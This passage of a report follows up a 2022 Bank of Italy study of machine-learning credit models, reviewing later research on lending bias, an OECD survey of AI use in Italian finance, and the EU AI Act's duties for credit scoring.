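| The model does not decide automatically, or is not used to grant loans | An analyst who sees one case at a time may not notice a pattern across groups |
| The developers made no explicitly discriminatory assumptions | A proxy can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it |
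| The model does not retrain automatically | A model can already contain bias from the data used to build it |

The first reason has some force for models that only monitor existing loans. None of the three replaces a comparison of results across groups.

### Does machine learning make discrimination worse?

Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues concluded from the economic literature, mainly from three studies, that the evidence up to then did not indicate that machine learning could amplify discrimination compared with traditional statistical methods.

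Bartlett and colleagues (2021) found that Latino and African-American borrowers in the United States paid about 0.08 percentage points more for mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent characteristics. The disparity was about a third smaller at fintech lenders, and refusal rates there did not differ between the groups. Bono and colleagues (2021) used detailed British data to simulate a switch to machine learning. The new model was more accurate but neither worsened nor removed potential bias linked to ethnicity or sex.

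The third study, by Fuster and colleagues (2020), gives more cause for concern. In a simulation of US mortgages, machine learning widened access to credit and narrowed the gaps in approval rates between groups. But it also increased the differences in what borrowers paid and left some Black and Hispanic borrowers worse off.

Three studies of American and British lending, the most recent from 2021, are weak evidence about models in Italy. The conclusion also only compares models with older methods, which may themselves discriminate. In Italy, Alesina, Lotti and Mistrulli (2013) found that women who owned very small firms paid higher interest than men, even when their firms were no riskier. Albareto and Mistrulli (2011) found that immigrants' small firms paid about 0.7 percentage points more than comparable Italian-owned ones, though the gap narrowed as their credit histories grew longer. A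 machine-learning model could preserve differences like these and still be no worse than the method it replaced.

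## How was the study received, and do later surveys and rules bear it out?

The study seems to have drawn little response, most of it from Italian legal scholars. They treated the survey as evidence of what lenders were doing and did not dispute its findings.

In 2023, banking lawyers cited the study to show that lenders often lacked the skills to build and control their models, that some bought finished scores from outside suppliers, and that few had tried data from the web or social media. The lawyers were most worried about the suppliers, which can influence who gets credit even though no banking supervisor oversees them directly. They suggested regulating these companies like credit rating agencies, which must register and meet rules on the transparency of their methods.

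They also pointed out that the Bank of Italy's outsourcing rules are stricter for non-bank finance companies than for banks. A finance company may not outsource critical parts of its lending process, with limited exceptions. So although the EBA's guidelines on automated models don't apply to non-banks, they have less freedom than banks to rely on credit scores produced by others.

A University of Milan group found that peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with investors online, collect data similar to what the Bank described. The group sent about 3,000 questionnaires to firms in five European countries that had borrowed this way, and 306 answered in full. The platforms had mostly asked these firms for accounts, business data and credit history, and seldom for social media profiles. The survey only weakly supports the Bank's finding, because just one firm in ten replied and a platform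 can look up a public profile without asking.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also lists the study among the Bank of Italy's research on AI in *L’intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani* (2026), a report on AI in Italian finance that it prepared with the Bank. The entry describes the study's scope but not its results. None of these authors went back to the ten lenders or tested their models.

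### A broader survey in 2025

The same report contains a much larger survey. In the second quarter of 2025 the OECD approached 917 financial firms in Italy and received 450 responses, including 99 from banks and 69 from firms in credit or securitisation. Thirty-nine per cent of all respondents and 59 per cent of the banks were using AI.

The two surveys counted different things, so that 59 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 61 per cent of models that were in use in 2022.

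| | Bank of Italy, 2022 | OECD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Ten lenders that were already working on machine learning | 450 firms from across finance, including insurers and pension funds |
| Technology | Machine learning for credit risk | AI of any kind, including chatbots and translation |
| Most percentages refer to | Models | Firms |

A bank that uses AI only to translate documents counts towards the 59 per cent, so a rise or fall between the surveys would not show whether the use of AI in credit scoring had changed.

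The OECD's questionnaire listed 52 possible uses of AI, one of which was assessing borrowers and pricing loans. The published chart shows only the ten most common uses and gives no count for credit assessment, which was not among them. This use missed the top ten partly because of how the researchers grouped the answers. They combined several listed uses under fraud detection, which came first, but counted credit assessment on its own.

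The results suggest that language models were still little used in lending decisions. Among the 174 firms that used AI, 84 per cent were using or developing generative language models, but credit assessment was one of the least common uses of general-purpose AI.

Firms explained their models in more varied ways than the ten lenders, which had relied on post hoc explanation. Of the 81 firms that answered the question about this, 49 per cent took steps at the design stage, such as choosing inputs that people can understand. Post hoc techniques that work with any type of model were used by 46 per cent, and firms mentioned Shapley values most often. One firm said it used readable models where it could, and applied Shapley values or LIME when it needed a more complex one. These shares probably overstate how common such practices are, because the question was optional and more than half of the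 AI users skipped it. Some of the design-stage measures, such as careful wording of prompts, apply to chatbots rather than credit models.

Of the 142 firms that answered, three quarters had AI that supported people without acting on its own, and 8 per cent had uses that ran without human control. Human control was also the norm in the 2022 study, and neither study has figures on how often people overruled the system.

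AI users relied heavily on outside suppliers, but mostly in a different way from the outsourcing in the 2022 study. Seventy-four per cent used other companies' cloud services, which does not necessarily mean that an outsider had designed the model. The closest match is the 25 per cent that had outside help implementing models.

The figures on governance are the most useful for judging whether the weaknesses of 2022 persisted. Only 16 per cent of all respondents had governance arrangements specifically for AI, 11 per cent had data rules that covered ethics, bias and discrimination, and 10 per cent told customers that they used AI. These shares are low partly because most respondents did not use AI. But even if every firm with such data rules used AI, those firms would make up only about 28 per cent of AI users, and the firms that told customers would make up at most about 26 per cent.

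Some firms told the OECD that they avoided sensitive data, such as sex or ethnic origin, when developing models that affect customers. The Bank's staff had described the weakness of this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, three years earlier. Only 7 per cent of respondents said their operational staff fully understood AI.

The survey is therefore consistent with the 2022 findings on bias, customer information and skills, but it does not confirm them for credit models specifically.

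### Lending by banks that use AI

The Bank's 2022 study described models and controls but did not cover their effect on borrowers. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) examined that effect for Italian companies in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, asking whether AI changes how a bank treats its long-standing customers.

Over the years, a bank learns things about a firm that its competitors don't know. In normal times it can exploit this by charging the firm more for loans, since the firm would struggle to convince another bank that it is sound. In a crisis the same knowledge can help the firm, because its bank has better grounds to keep lending.

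Gambacorta and colleagues used a regular Bank of Italy survey that asks banks about their investments in technology. They classed a bank as an "AI bank" from the year it first invested in AI to assess borrowers better. They then matched the answers with loan records from 2019 and 2020, covering 170,645 firms.

Each firm in the sample borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter. This removed differences in firms' demand for credit. They also filtered out anything that changed a bank's lending to all its customers at once. They could then test whether a long relationship made more difference at one type of bank than at the other.

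At banks without AI, the length of a customer's relationship with the bank mattered more once the pandemic began. In a policy brief on the study, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi report that the effect on loan growth of doubling that length was 1.36 percentage points higher in the crisis than in normal times. The effect on interest rates was 0.09 percentage points lower, to the borrower's benefit. At AI banks, neither effect changed significantly. Long-standing customers got better terms from AI banks than from other banks in normal times, but no better terms during the crisis.

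AI banks responded more than other banks to a firm's own results. When a firm's operating earnings rose by €0.8 million, the interest rate on its term loans fell by 0.35 percentage points at AI banks and 0.13 points at the others. Quarterly growth in those loans rose by 1.0 per cent at AI banks and 0.4 per cent at the others.

Investment followed a similar pattern. During the crisis, firms with longer banking relationships invested more. The difference in investment between firms with fairly long and fairly short relationships was about 24 per cent of total assets for firms with no AI bank among their lenders, and about 15 per cent for firms that borrowed only from AI banks.

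Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that AI may make the supply of credit depend less on the state of the economy. The 2022 study had raised the opposite concern, that machine-learning models react more to current conditions. Both could be true. A bank that watches each firm's earnings closely may ignore the economic cycle itself, but in an ordinary recession many firms' earnings fall together, and the bank would then cut lending to all of them. The pandemic is a poor test of this because government guarantees supported much of the new lending.

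The study has other limits. It assumes that banks that had invested in AI used it for all their loans. There were never more than 14 of these banks, and they may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. The study also leaves out firms with a single lender, which are likely to depend most on their bank.

The data also give a rough measure of how common AI was in credit scoring, which the 2022 survey lacked. At the start of 2019, 9 of the 124 banks in the sample were AI banks, and by the end of 2020, 14 of 117 were. This supports the 2022 study's statement that use was growing but not yet widespread, at least by number of banks. But the adopters were large, and in December 2019 they accounted for €455 billion of lending, about 38 per cent of the sample's total. Many Italian firms were therefore already borrowing from a bank that had invested in the technology.

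### The AI Act

The final version of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, kept credit scoring on its list of high-risk uses. The entry covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

About 25 of the 38 models scored companies and would fall outside it, although a model for small businesses might be covered if it also scores sole traders, who are legally individuals.

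The Act applies to a retail model if it is intended to evaluate creditworthiness, so lenders could not avoid it by arguing, as they had under the GDPR, that an analyst makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals.

Several of its duties address weaknesses that the Bank's staff had found. Some apply to the developer, which may be the lender or an outside supplier, and others apply to the lender using the system.

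| Weakness in 2022 | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| No correction for historical bias | The developer must examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct it |
| Few checks for discrimination | The lender must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it |
| Suppliers that provided only a final score | The developer must tell the lender how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output |
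| Users with limited knowledge of AI | The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Customers told little | The lender must inform people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them |

The Act does not define fairness, so lenders will still have to choose a definition. But deleting sensitive attributes will hardly count as examining the data for bias. To check for ethnic bias, a developer may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally restricts. The Act allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

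On general governance, by contrast, the AI Act relies on existing law. A bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules is treated as meeting most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system. This is consistent with the study's assessment that prudential rules could contain much of the risk. The EU added duties mainly on bias and individual rights, where the lenders' controls had been weakest.

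Lenders were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the date to 2 December 2027. Italian consumers will therefore probably gain their new rights to an explanation of credit assessments in mid-2027, before developers have to examine their data for bias.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using a retail model from 2022 after the deadline without correcting its historical bias. Lenders that retrain their models regularly will need to know when an update counts as a significant change.

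The Act is also unclear about whether it covers logistic regression, the older technique. The OECD recommends clarifying when simple statistical methods like this fall outside the legal definition of AI. If a logistic scorecard is exempt, a lender could train it on the same past decisions as a tree ensemble and reproduce the same bias without having to meet any of these duties. About one in five firms that responded to the 2025 survey named unclear regulation as an obstacle to using AI.

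### The Bank of Italy's role

The Bank of Italy will enforce these duties on lenders. Under the AI Act, the authority that supervises a financial firm also oversees the high-risk AI systems used in the firm's financial services, and Italy's Law 132 of 2025 confirms the Bank in that role. The role covers systems that lenders use as well as those they build, so it should give the Bank some influence over the scores that lenders buy from unsupervised suppliers.

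So far, the Bank has mostly gathered information. According to the OECD, the Bank's inspections touch on AI when they cover IT and credit risk but do not yet focus on it. Smaller banks assess their own IT risks for the Bank, and a selected group of them also answers questions about machine learning. The Bank also runs a fintech survey every two years, and the 2025 survey included questions about generative AI and the effects of the AI Act.

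The Bank also encourages firms to experiment. In 2021 its innovation centre, Milano Hub, devoted its first call for projects to AI and received 40 proposals, more than half of them on digital lending and deposits. AI was the focus of 33 per cent of the projects that firms brought to the Bank's fintech contact point in 2023 and 38 per cent in 2024.

The OECD recommends that Italian authorities publish clearer expectations for the firms they supervise, help them manage their suppliers, and promote explanation methods suited to the importance of each use. These proposals to the Bank do not commit it to act.

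Enforcing the Act will take the Bank beyond its usual work on credit risk. An inspector checking whether a model predicts default accurately has little reason to compare its results for women and men. The Bank will therefore need to ask for evidence that most of the ten lenders it surveyed did not collect.
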